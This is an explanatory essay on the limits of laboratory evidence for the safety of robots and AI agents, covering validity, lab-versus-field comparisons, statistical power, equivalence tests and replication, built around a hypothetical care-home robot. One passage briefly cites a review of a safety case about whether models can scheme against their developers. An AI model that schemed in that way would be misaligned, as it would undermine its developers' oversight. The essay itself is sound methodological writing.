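# Why laboratory demonstrations of safe human-AI interaction may not generalize

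## What a laboratory study of safe interaction can claim

Human-robot interaction (HRI) research studies how people and robots behave toward each other. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's goal as efficient, safe and comfortable collaboration, with robots that range from mechanical arms to humanoids. Much of what the field has learned about method also applies to chatbots and to software agents that act for a user. An "interactive AI agent" is a robot, chatbot or software agent whose effects depend on an exchange with a person. That dependence makes these agents awkward to test. An engineer can test a brake on a bench, but whether a robot carrying tea will scald someone depends partly on what the person does.

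In *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues reviewed all 101 full papers from the main human-robot interaction conference between 2013 and 2015. Of the 96 that reported a study, 72 ran it in a laboratory, meaning that the participants came to the researchers, and only 5 had anyone meet the robot in more than one session. Among studies that stated participants' ages and whose participants were neither children nor elderly, 87% drew on a university population. Robots have changed a great deal since then, but many of the same methods are still in use. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models, and they describe laboratory experiments and questionnaires after the session, alongside field deployments in homes, classrooms and care centers.

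### Twenty-four students and a care home

In a hypothetical but typical study, a university laboratory builds an assistant robot that fetches small objects and hands them to people. It has a wheeled base, one arm and a language model for speech. The team recruits 24 students by email. Each student reads a consent form, hears a short explanation and spends 20 minutes in a tidy room asking the robot for a cup, a book or a phone. An experimenter sits in the corner with a stop button. (In many such studies, a second experimenter, out of sight, would control part of what the robot does.) Software logs every contact between robot and person, and afterwards the student fills in a questionnaire about how safe the robot felt.

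Suppose a team tests a robot with people in a laboratory. Nobody gets hit, the ratings are high, and the team concludes in its paper that people can interact with the robot safely. A company licenses the design, and a year later its salespeople tell care homes that the robot is proven safe with people.

Nobody in this story has lied, and the students were fine. But *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, recommends asking three questions in this sort of situation: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The salespeople would struggle to say exactly what they are claiming.

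### Turning "it was safe" into a claim

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, recommends avoiding the word "safe" where possible because the public tends to hear it as protection from all hazards. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Because "safety helmet" sounds like a guarantee, the guide prefers "protective helmet", which gives the purpose.

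The same treatment turns "it was safe" into a behavioral safety claim, a statement that a given system, used by given people under given conditions, causes a given harm at no more than a given rate. For the assistant robot, the claim might be that over twelve months, Model R with software version 1.0, used by residents and staff in care-home bedrooms and corridors with no engineer present, will cause injuries that need medical treatment no more than once per 100,000 hours of operation.

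Safety engineers already write in roughly this form. They usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for claiming that system X meets defined thresholds for deployment in context C. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through the example of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. One challenge they consider is that the agent's capabilities may grow within the period the claim covers, which is a good reason to state both the period and the agent's version.

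Even experts can easily leave parts out of a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers. The reviewers found that the case did not define the system, which left it unclear what the case was about, and did not set a numerical target for risk.

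Set against the full claim, the student study looks like this:

| Part of the claim | What the team observed | What the care-home claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| System version | One prototype, with its builders nearby | The product, after every later update, behaves the same way |
| Users | 24 students | Frail residents, some with dementia, plus staff and visitors, respond much as students do |
| Setting | One tidy, quiet room | Rugs, walking frames, noise and other residents make no difference |
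| Period | 20 minutes each, 8 hours in all | Months of daily use bring no new behavior |
| Harm | Logged contacts, and how safe students felt | These track falls, burns and bad advice |
| Rate | Zero contacts in 8 hours | At most one injury per 100,000 hours |

Some assumptions in the right-hand column are much better supported than others. If the motors physically cannot push harder than a certain force, that limit also holds in a care home, although a push that barely affects a student might still knock over a resident. There is much less reason to assume that residents will step aside when the arm swings out.

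Some of these assumptions are also outside the manufacturer's control. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) divides responsibility between providers, who supply evidence of capabilities and known limitations, and deployers, who justify that this evidence applies locally. A care home that runs the robot at night with one nurse on the floor is using it under different conditions from those tested, and only the care home is in a position to know that.

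Careful researchers state most of these limits themselves. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid robot approached 41 seated people in a straight line at 0.4 metres per second, and they pressed a button to stop it. *CALM* lists among its limitations the use of one robot, one speed and four fixed arm positions. It also notes that people outside a laboratory might step back, turn sideways, talk to the robot or show no visible response. Problems usually arise later, when someone cites the finding without these limitations.

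### Three kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments on people using AI. It takes its definitions of the different ways a conclusion can go wrong from an older framework by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

Internal validity is the degree to which the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Suppose the team also compares two versions of the robot, one that slows down near people and one that does not, and the slowing version makes fewer contacts. If all the slowing sessions took place in the second week, by which time the experimenter had learned to tell students where to stand, then the experimenter may deserve the credit. Assigning students to versions at random, in the same weeks, would fix this. (It would not fix the low statistical power of a comparison with twelve people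 a side, meaning its low chance of detecting a real effect.)

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, times and versions of the system. Suppose a study correctly found that slowing a robot down prevented contacts with students. In a care home, an unsteady resident might try to lean on the slow robot and fall. The causal finding would still be correct, but the robot would have created a new risk of falls. HRI researchers often use the term ecological validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines as the degree to which laboratory results generalize to the real world.

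Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues report that researchers still routinely assess "perceived safety", how comfortable and secure people feel, often with a standard form called the Godspeed questionnaire. The questionnaire measures comfort well, but higher scores could even accompany a greater risk of injury, since people may stand closer to a robot they find reassuring. Physical measurements have a milder form of the same problem. In *CALM*, the equipment recorded distance only once the robot had fully stopped, so the measurement depends on both the person's decision and how long the robot took to stop.

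Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A well-run experiment on a badly chosen outcome gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". The original study of 24 students had no comparison group and made no causal claim, so internal validity was mostly irrelevant. Nearly all its problems are with external and construct validity, and better randomization would not fix them.

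Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the amount of evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond what was measured. Their example is an AI system that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems. Inferring that it reasons like a human expert needs far more support than inferring that it can also do linear algebra from a textbook. They also point out that evidence too weak for a grand claim can still support a modest one. This seems right for laboratory studies of safe interaction. "This robot, in this room, did not touch any of 24 students in 8 hours" is true and useful to the engineers, but a claim about safety in care homes would need much more evidence.

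*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same framework to AI agents to assess whether tests of properties such as situational awareness measure those properties and whether the results carry over to other settings. The distinctions also apply to systems without bodies.

### Getting the same result twice

Repeating a laboratory study can show that its result replicates, but does little to show that it generalizes. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines replicability as consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations. If a second laboratory recruits another 24 students, gives each of them 20 minutes and also logs no contacts, the finding has replicated,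 but this adds almost nothing to what is known about safety in the care home. Ten more such replications would narrow the uncertainty about students in tidy rooms without testing any other assumption.

If a result does not replicate under the same conditions, there is little reason to expect it under new ones, so replication is a necessary first step. Human-robot interaction (HRI) research has had its own difficulties with replication.

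Usage is looser than these definitions. *Crisis Ahead* (2022), a review of replicability in HRI user studies, lists generalizing to other populations and situations as one purpose of replication. That is reasonable if the new study deliberately changes the population, but a reader who sees only the word "replicated" cannot tell whether it did.

A simple remedy is for researchers to discuss the expected constraints on generality, as the National Academies recommend. They would state which features of the method could change without affecting the result and which must stay the same. For the assistant robot, they would list the color of the walls as a feature that could change, and the user's ability to see the arm and step out of its way as one that must stay the same. A care-home manager who read this would know to ask whether the residents can see the arm and move away in time.

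### From video clips to real corridors

Researchers can choose from a range of study types, and mostly they give up control as they gain realism.

In the most controlled studies, participants watch videos of a robot online or meet it in virtual reality. Hundreds can take part at low cost, and in virtual reality researchers can stage a collision without hurting anyone. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) notes that these studies leave out factors including motor noise, distraction and the psychological effect of being in the same room as a machine. It also cites meta-analyses in which the effects of physical presence are sometimes subtle and depend on context, so these studies are still useful. They can show whether people understand a warning light, but not what happens when a robot's arm touches someone's shoulder.

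Laboratory experiments put a real person beside a real robot. *Multimodal Interaction and Intention Communication for Industrial Robots* (2025) defends them as a compromise that gives precise measurements of real behavior under repeatable conditions. In its scripted scene, a participant carries a tin can to a table, where a robot comes up and asks for help loading a large box onto a forklift. But the controlled room and the instructions distort how people behave, according to Francis and colleagues. Researchers can partly address this by building the experiment around an encounter they have already seen cause trouble elsewhere, such as a head-on approach.

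Staged encounters are less controlled. Researchers recruit people for a social event, such as a "Robot Happy Hour", and let robots move among them. This produces many unscripted meetings in a short time, though everyone knows the event is artificial.

Researchers can also deploy robots in places they partly control, such as an office or a campus building. These deployments can run for a long time. Francis and colleagues mention one that covered 1,000 kilometres on a college campus and another, at Google, that covered more than 3,000. But the researchers have to tell the occupants about the robots, and the occupants get used to them, which changes how they react. Field studies go furthest from the laboratory, into malls and streets where passers-by have no connection to the experiment. People behave naturally there, but researchers can't repeat any single encounter, and the work is expensive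 and potentially dangerous. A field study must also be very large for rare events to recur often enough to analyze.

Francis and colleagues propose a cycle in which deployments and field studies reveal problems and laboratory experiments then examine them precisely, so this should not be read as a ranking with the laboratory near the bottom. For example, a supervised trial in one care home might reveal that residents lean on the robot. The laboratory is then the right place to measure how much weight tips it over. A laboratory study could not easily have discovered the leaning, because its student participants do not lean on the robot.

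### Why safety claims suffer most

These limits apply to any finding about people and machines, including whether people like a robot or keep talking to it. They are more serious for safety claims, for reasons that make each other worse.

Each of the 24 students has an opinion of the robot and so contributes to the average, but almost none of them will be injured, even if the robot is dangerous. Suppose it injures someone once per 1,000 hours, a hundred times more often than the claim allows. The chance of getting through 8 hours of testing without an injury is still about 99.2%, yet fifty care homes that each run it for ten hours a day would see an injury every two days on average. The experimenter with the stop button makes an injury during testing even less likely, and no ethics board would approve the study without that safeguard.

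Short studies of chatbots can also miss delayed harms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to track over-reliance, loss of skill and psychological effects, and warns that such harms may emerge only after sustained use or once the tool is gone. Adding participants to a 20-minute session would not reveal harms that appear later.

The people most at risk are also the least likely to take part in a laboratory study. ISO/IEC use the term "vulnerable consumer" for someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. They say suppliers should foresee the predictable behavior of elderly people, children and people with disabilities, even when it departs from the intended use. Testing a robot on students instead of residents may only slightly overstate how much residents will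 like it, but if residents fall more easily, the study has left out the people most likely to be hurt.

Errors about safety are also more serious than errors about enjoyment. A company that overestimates how much people will enjoy its robot loses sales or finds that the appeal was mostly novelty, whereas overestimating safety may leave someone with a broken hip. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy threshold partly because errors differ in this way, and asks assessors to set the required evidence by the severity of an error, who bears it and whether anyone can reverse it. By that standard, the same study of 24 people can be adequate for the claim "students enjoyed using the robot" and far too thin for "residents will not be hurt by it".

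## How often laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory

The results from the study of 24 students might still hold in care homes. The best evidence on how often laboratory findings hold elsewhere comes from psychology, where researchers have studied many of the same questions inside and outside the laboratory.

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared average effect sizes, meaning how strongly one thing changes another, in the laboratory and in the field. The averages covered 38 topics, including aggression, leadership style and memory, and came from 21 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many earlier studies. Laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that field effects rise in exact step with laboratory effects, and 0 would mean that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.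 Anderson and colleagues concluded that psychological laboratories had mostly produced truths rather than trivialities.

Agreement between laboratory and field results varied a lot by topic. The presence of a weapon made people more aggressive by 0.21 standard deviations in the laboratory and by a similar amount, 0.17, in the field. People who used flattery and similar tactics were evaluated 0.38 standard deviations more favorably in university studies, but slightly less favorably in the field.

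### 217 comparisons

Other researchers cited this result about 150 times, often as a reason to expect a new laboratory finding to generalize. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, tested whether it justified that expectation, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, after Mitchell excluded one extreme pair (0.64 with the pair included). But it varied widely by subfield and by the size of the laboratory effect. Mitchell also expressed each effect as a correlation, so the effect sizes in the table run from −1 to 1 as well.

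| Comparisons | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial-organizational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Small laboratory effects (up to 0.20) | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium (above 0.20, up to 0.40) | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large (above 0.40) | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

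Without industrial-organizational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation drops to 0.55. Squaring the correlation for each subfield gives the share of the variation in field effects that laboratory effects account for, which is about 79% in industrial-organizational psychology and about 28% in social psychology.

In 30 comparisons the effect changed sign, so something that raised an outcome in the laboratory lowered it in the field, or the reverse. Some of these reversals are probably trivial, since they include cases where both effects are close to zero, such as 0.03 in the laboratory and −0.02 in the field. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, notes that small effects can flip much more easily than large ones. Still, more than a fifth of the small laboratory effects reversed, and a product designed around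 one of those might have made things worse.

Social psychologists have a poorer record partly because they study more small effects. Effect size can't explain the whole difference, because small effects from industrial-organizational laboratories also did better than small effects from social ones (0.53 against 0.30). In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests that another reason is that psychologists who study work often try to copy the workplace in the laboratory, whereas social psychologists more often try to produce the right feeling or thought by artificial means. If so, a robot experiment in which warehouse staff load real boxes beside the real machine would be more likely to generalize than one in which students imagine relying on it.

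That is a plausible explanation, but Mitchell did not test it, and there are exceptions. Leadership studies by social psychologists transferred better than those by industrial-organizational psychologists (correlations of 0.93 and 0.63, each based on a handful of comparisons). Studies of gender differences transferred poorly, with a correlation of 0.28.

### Right order, wrong size

A correlation mostly shows whether effects keep their order. If every effect in the field were a tenth of its size in the laboratory, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though every laboratory figure would be ten times too large.

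Mitchell's data have a milder version of this problem. The mean difference between laboratory and field effects was only 0.01 because overestimates and underestimates canceled out. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a typical error was about as large as the average effect, which was 0.17.

For many purposes this doesn't matter much. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea is worth pursuing can manage with the right order. A behavioral safety claim, however, contains a rate. Suppose that the assistant robot, with no precautions, would injure someone five times per 100,000 hours, and a laboratory experiment suggests that slowing down near people prevents 80% of these injuries. That leaves one injury per 100,000 hours, just within the limit in the care-home claim. If slowing down prevents only 40% of injuries among residents, three remain. The laboratory was right that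 slowing down helps, and perhaps right that it helps more than a warning light, but the safety claim is false. (People who validate driving simulators have names for this distinction. A simulator with relative validity gets the direction or order of effects right, and one with absolute validity also gets their size right.)

Effects can shrink by much more than half outside the laboratory. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* combines the results of experiments on pay schemes that present a bonus as something workers stand to lose. These schemes raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and by 0.02 in field experiments.

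*Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?* (Baumeister, 2020) gives reasons why laboratory effects can be larger or smaller than real-world ones. They can be larger because participants have few distractions and follow instructions about where to look. They can be smaller because researchers can't ethically or affordably reproduce real-world conditions. Baumeister's own experiments on choking under pressure offered students a few dollars to do well at a game, which creates much less pressure than a championship final. Both errors could occur in a single session with a robot. Students might notice every warning tone because they have nothing else to do, and never panic because an experimenter is holding the stop button.

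Baumeister also argues that the size of an effect in the laboratory has no reliable relationship to its size in daily life, except perhaps where the two situations are very alike. This seems too strong, since the correlation for large effects was 0.83. But Baumeister accepts that if one effect is consistently larger than another in the laboratory, it is reasonable to assume by default that it is larger outside too, and Mitchell's results fit this quite well.

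Some effects shrink for reasons that have little to do with laboratories. *Generalisability*, a chapter from an online text on trial design, cites a comparison of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in trials by nudge units, the teams that run such schemes for governments. Selective publication, made worse by small trials, explained about 70% of the gap. A safety team that relied on published studies of warning signals could be misled in the same way, even if every study had taken place in a real factory.

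A single robot study will probably also predict field results less well than the 0.71 figure suggests. These comparisons use averages, usually over many experiments, so the peculiarities of individual experiments partly cancel out. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that topics with enough studies for a meta-analysis are usually ones where the research has gone well. Mitchell's subfields do not include human-robot interaction.

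Applying these figures to the 24 students raises another problem. Psychologists were comparing effects, such as the difference an incentive makes or the link between a trait and a behavior. The student study had no comparison group and recorded only an absence of contacts. Even a high correlation between laboratory and field effects would not directly show whether that absence will continue.

### Robots in the room and robots on screens

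HRI researchers have studied a related change, from a robot on a screen or in a headset to one in the same room. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, combined studies that compared physical and non-physical versions of the same type of robot. The outcomes were anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), social presence (how far it seems like a real social actor) and engagement (how far people want to keep interacting with it). They found 77 relevant publications, but only 10 to 12 had enough data on each outcome, and they then removed a few outliers.

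| Outcome | Studies with data | Studies after removing outliers | Average difference, as a correlation (95% confidence interval) | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 12 | 11 | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) | 64% |
| Social presence | 12 | 9 | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.16) | 79% |
| Engagement | 10 | 9 | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.04) | 75% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that non-physical robots are viable alternatives to physical ones. This is fairly reasonable for anthropomorphism, but the other two intervals are too wide to support it. They extend to −0.41, more than twice the size of the average effect in Mitchell's data, so the studies are compatible with no difference or quite a large one. To show that two conditions give the same result, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller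 than a limit they chose in advance.

The I² values in the last column are another reason for caution. They estimate how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, and they range from 64% to 79%. Physical presence therefore probably matters in some situations and not in others, and averaging the two can produce an effect near zero. Esterwood and colleagues found that the difference between screens and virtual reality did not explain the variation in anthropomorphism and social presence. The participants were also mostly young, with average ages of about 28 to 31, so the results are a weak guide to how people in their eighties would react.

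Even proven equivalence on these outcomes would not be a finding about safety, because they are mostly perceptions. Every study of anthropomorphism relied on participants' own judgments, as did all but one study of social presence. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich, 2024) illustrates the problem, although that was not its purpose. In the experiment, 29 people assembled structures from blocks, some beside a real robot arm and others with a simulated arm in a web browser. The main question was whether the two groups would build in similar ways, and they broadly did. Their answers also did not differ significantly on any of six items about trust and perceived safety, including whether they were comfortable that the robot would not hurt them.

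But the simulated arm could not have hurt anyone. If people give similar ratings whether or not injury is possible, the ratings are a poor measure of injury risk. The similar scores may have other explanations. In the laboratory group, 40% had worked with robots before, and Hümmer and colleagues accept that finding no difference does not prove there is none.

People may also behave differently when their self-reports are the same. Esterwood and colleagues note that their results conflict with an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, which found that physical robots produced stronger results on objective measures but not on subjective ones. If the earlier result is correct, people could describe a real robot and a virtual one in the same terms but stand in different places around them, and a safety engineer would care much more about where they stand.

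*A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that used virtual, augmented or mixed reality to investigate social robots. In 15 of them, participants did not interact with the robot at all. Virtual reality is still useful for scenes such as a robot leading people out of a burning building.

### What laboratories do better

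Field experiments have become so popular in economics that *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) defends laboratory research against neglect, even though List has long advocated field experiments.

List's case rests partly on what an experiment needs to show cause and effect. Researchers must assign people to conditions at random, each person's result must depend only on their own condition, everyone must receive their assigned condition, and the researchers must be able to record every outcome. A laboratory can enforce all four requirements, while in an ordinary setting researchers fully control only the random assignment.

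Suppose a trial in a care home sets half of the robots to slow down near people. Residents who get used to the slow robots may start walking in front of the fast ones. Nurses in a hurry may turn the slow mode off, and a resident who breaks a hip may leave for hospital before anyone records the cause. The trial could easily find no benefit from a feature that works. A laboratory experiment would be much more likely to detect the benefit, though it might misjudge its size.

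List expresses the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in ordinary use as a sum:

τ_lab − τ° = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Here τ_lab is the effect in the laboratory, and τ° is the effect in the population and setting of interest when nobody knows a study is taking place. The four terms on the right are the parts of the gap that come from studying different people (S), using an artificial environment (E), participants' awareness of being studied (A) and some people declining to take part (P). The terms can have opposite signs, so a laboratory result may be accurate because its errors happen to cancel.

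Removing one difference between the laboratory and the field can leave the others as large as before. List describes professional bidders who avoided the "winner's curse", the tendency of auction winners to overpay, in the kind of auction they knew but not in an unfamiliar laboratory format. Testing the assistant robot with nurses would be better than testing it with students, but nurses in a strange room might not handle it as they would on their own corridor. Results from a field experiment may not hold everywhere either. In List's example, applying a result from a retailer's customers in Atlanta in 2026 to Phoenix in 2030 requires further argument.

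Laboratories also protect participants, who know they are in a study and have agreed to it, and someone can stop the machine. List defends experiments on people who do not know they are taking part, partly because companies and governments already try out untested policies on millions of people without asking. That argument is reasonable for experiments on prices or charity letters, but much harder to accept for a machine that might knock over a frail person. Early tests of such a machine have to happen somewhere controlled, even if the results are less realistic.

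Early testing catches bad designs as well. Mitchell accepts that some experiments are meant to find out what is possible and don't need to resemble ordinary life. If the robot's arm pins one student against a table, the team knows this can happen and should redesign the robot before taking it to a care home. Some laboratory failures may be false alarms, but a false alarm wastes only some engineering time.

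This screening will miss problems that the laboratory prevents. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) cites field observations of coffee robots in Japan, where workers ran into errors, often daily, and had to work out for themselves how to fix them. In a laboratory, an engineer would normally step in, so the study would not show how a busy café worker handles a fault. Failing a laboratory test is therefore good evidence against a design, but passing one is much weaker evidence for it.

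### Which findings transfer best

On this record, a laboratory finding is most likely to hold elsewhere when the effect is large and is used to predict the direction of a change or which of two options will work better. Copying the real task closely probably helps too. If slowing the robot halves the number of contacts while warehouse staff load real boxes in the laboratory, it will very likely reduce contacts in the warehouse, though perhaps not by half. Small effects and differences between men and women are much less dependable, and a company should not base a safety feature on either without a field test.

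The exact size of a laboratory effect holds up less well outside the laboratory than its direction, and the psychological comparisons did not test whether findings that nothing went wrong hold up at all. The claim that the assistant robot is safe for care homes depends on both an effect's size and a finding of no harm. If the team had compared two versions of the robot and found that the slower one made far fewer contacts, a care-home manager would have good reason to ask for the slower one, but would still not know how many residents it was likely to injure.

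## Small samples and failed replications

The care-home manager can rely on a comparison between two versions of the robot only if the study had enough people to detect a difference. Many HRI studies probably have too few. In *Crisis Ahead*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara collected sample sizes from meta-analyses of the field. The median sample was 29 participants in studies of children's trust in robots, 37 in studies of personal space, 22 in studies of robots at work, and 21 in studies of the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel at robots that look almost human. About three quarters of studies on robot-assisted cognitive training had fewer than 20 participants.

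An equally broad count for more recent years is hard to find, and sample sizes vary a lot between individual studies. In *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), 15 blindfolded people held the handle of a robot guide dog and rated how safe they felt. *M2HRI* (2026) had 105 online participants, but they were split into seven groups, so each comparison between two of the robot's personalities involved only 15 people per group. One experiment in *MOFU* (2025), a study of a fluffy robot that expands and contracts, had 207 usable participants. Research on people and computers in general has often used small samples too. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 count in which the median user study at leading venues such as the CHI conference had 20 participants.

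### How power works

Whether 22 people are enough depends on the size of the effect. *Crisis Ahead* cites a summary of a century of social psychology in which the average effect was a correlation of r = 0.21. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to d = 2r/√(1 − r²) = 0.43, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between the group averages. HRI researchers study many of the same topics, such as attitudes and personality, so they should expect effects of roughly this size.

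Suppose 11 people use the ordinary assistant robot, 11 use the slower version, and the team counts how often each person has to dodge the arm. Suppose also that slowing the robot really reduces dodging by 0.43 standard deviations.

Even if the two versions were identical, the averages of two groups of 11 would typically differ by about 0.43 standard deviations by chance, which is about as large as the true effect. Researchers call a difference statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With groups of 11, this threshold is 0.89 standard deviations. The true effect is less than half of that, so the study detects it only if chance inflates the measured difference enough to reach the threshold, which happens about 16% of the time.

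That 16% is the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

| People per group | Power if the true difference is 0.43 | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16% | 0.89 |
| 15 | 21% | 0.75 |
| 30 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 64 | 67% | 0.35 |
| 86 | 80% | 0.30 |

Studies have more statistical power if each person tries both versions, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in how readily different people dodge. If people's scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, 22 people give a power of about 49%, and about 45 people are enough for 80%. In the robot experiment in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), each participant experienced all four conditions, and the researchers calculated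 that 38 people would give a power of 96% for the effect size they assumed.

This only works if the first version doesn't change how people respond to the second. If the fast robot has just startled someone, they may be more careful around the slow one. Random ordering, which the touch study used, keeps this effect from consistently favoring one version but doesn't remove it.

Power also depends on the effect size researchers assume when planning a study. The guide-dog team did calculate a sample size, but for a large effect. That is defensible in an exploratory study, but it left little chance of detecting a modest change in how safe people felt.

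### Why weak studies exaggerate

With 11 people per group, a difference has to reach 0.89 to count as significant, although the true difference is 0.43. Every significant result in the right direction is therefore at least twice the true difference. Statisticians call this the "winner's curse". The exaggeration is much smaller with 86 people per group, because results somewhat below the true value also count as significant.

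If journals mostly publish significant results, a care-home manager who reads the literature will mostly see exaggerated effects, and might expect the slower robot to prevent twice as many collisions as it does.

Testing many outcomes adds false findings to the exaggerated ones. Suppose the two versions are identical, and the team compares them on dodging, distance, comfort, trust and walking speed. Each test has a 95% chance of finding no difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five find no difference is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one false positive. A team that reports only the "significant improvement in trust" may not realize that the result is noise.

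The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five has to pass at 1% rather than 5%. But this also makes real effects harder to find, which limits how many hypotheses a small study can usefully test. In the example with groups of 11, power falls from 16% to about 5%.

Researchers can also run several tests without noticing, for instance by looking at the data before deciding which participants to exclude. In one large project, nearly 500 analysts examined the same datasets and frequently reached different conclusions (Max Planck Society, *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, 2026). Preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned sample size and analysis before collecting data, removes most of the freedom to make such choices afterward.

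Few human-robot interaction (HRI) researchers seem to have planned their sample sizes for statistical power, at least until recently. In *Have I Got the Power?* (2022), Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues checked 68 papers with human experiments from two conferences in 2019 and 2020. Five reported a power analysis, and only three of those had done it in advance.

### "No significant difference in safety"

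Low power is especially misleading when researchers hope to find no difference. Suppose an update to the robot's software makes people dodge more often, by 0.43 standard deviations. A study with 11 people on each version would find no significant difference 84% of the time, compared with 95% if the update had no effect. A manager learns almost nothing from a report of "no significant difference in safety", because that result was likely either way.

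With 86 people per group, the two figures would be 20% and 95%, and the same result would be fairly good evidence against a difference of this size. A manufacturer that wants to report no difference therefore has an incentive to keep its study small.

An equivalence test removes this incentive. An ordinary test requires evidence against the assumption that there is no difference, whereas an equivalence test requires evidence against the assumption that the difference is at least as large as some margin chosen in advance. A non-inferiority test does this in one direction only, so the manufacturer has to show that the update is not worse by more than the margin. This is usually the right test for safety, since it doesn't matter if the update turns out to be safer.

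Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check whether it stays within the margin. If two groups of 11 dodged the same amount on average, the 90% interval would still run from about −0.74 to 0.74 standard deviations. The study could not rule out that the update was considerably worse, so it would fail any reasonable test. The manufacturer would need about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless update is less than 0.2 standard deviations worse.

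Somebody still has to choose the margin, and a manufacturer could choose a generous one. For the care-home claim, it should come from the number of extra injuries that residents and regulators would tolerate, which is hard to express in standard deviations of dodging. (A study with no accidents at all raises a further problem, because injuries are rare.)

*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) used a Bayesian relative of this approach. The researchers set a "region of practical equivalence", a range of differences too small to matter, and counted an effect as clearly supported only if their whole estimated range lay above it. They calculated that a study with 25 participants would meet this standard 41% of the time for one comparison. The figure was 90% for another comparison, in a follow-up experiment where the effect was stronger. A small study is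 sometimes enough, but researchers can rarely be sure of that beforehand.

Null results are more informative when researchers have planned for them. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* compared methods for making language models better at working out what users think. It had 50 people in each of two groups, more than the 37 and 30 its power analysis required. Participants showed no strong and consistent preference, and the paper concludes that any differences are probably subtle, which seems fair. Subtle differences rarely matter much when they are in preference, but one in injury rates could matter a great deal across fifty care homes.

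### When researchers repeat the studies

If weak studies overstate effects, those effects should shrink when researchers repeat the studies with more people. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in fields including psychology, economics and education. Most replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern, while almost 10% produced a significant result with the opposite pattern. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 in the original studies to r = 0.10 in the replications.

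Researchers who base a new study's sample size on published results can recruit too few people. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 120 people, but detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780. If the published correlation is 0.25 and the true one is 0.10, a researcher who does the power analysis correctly will still have only about a 20% chance of detecting the effect.

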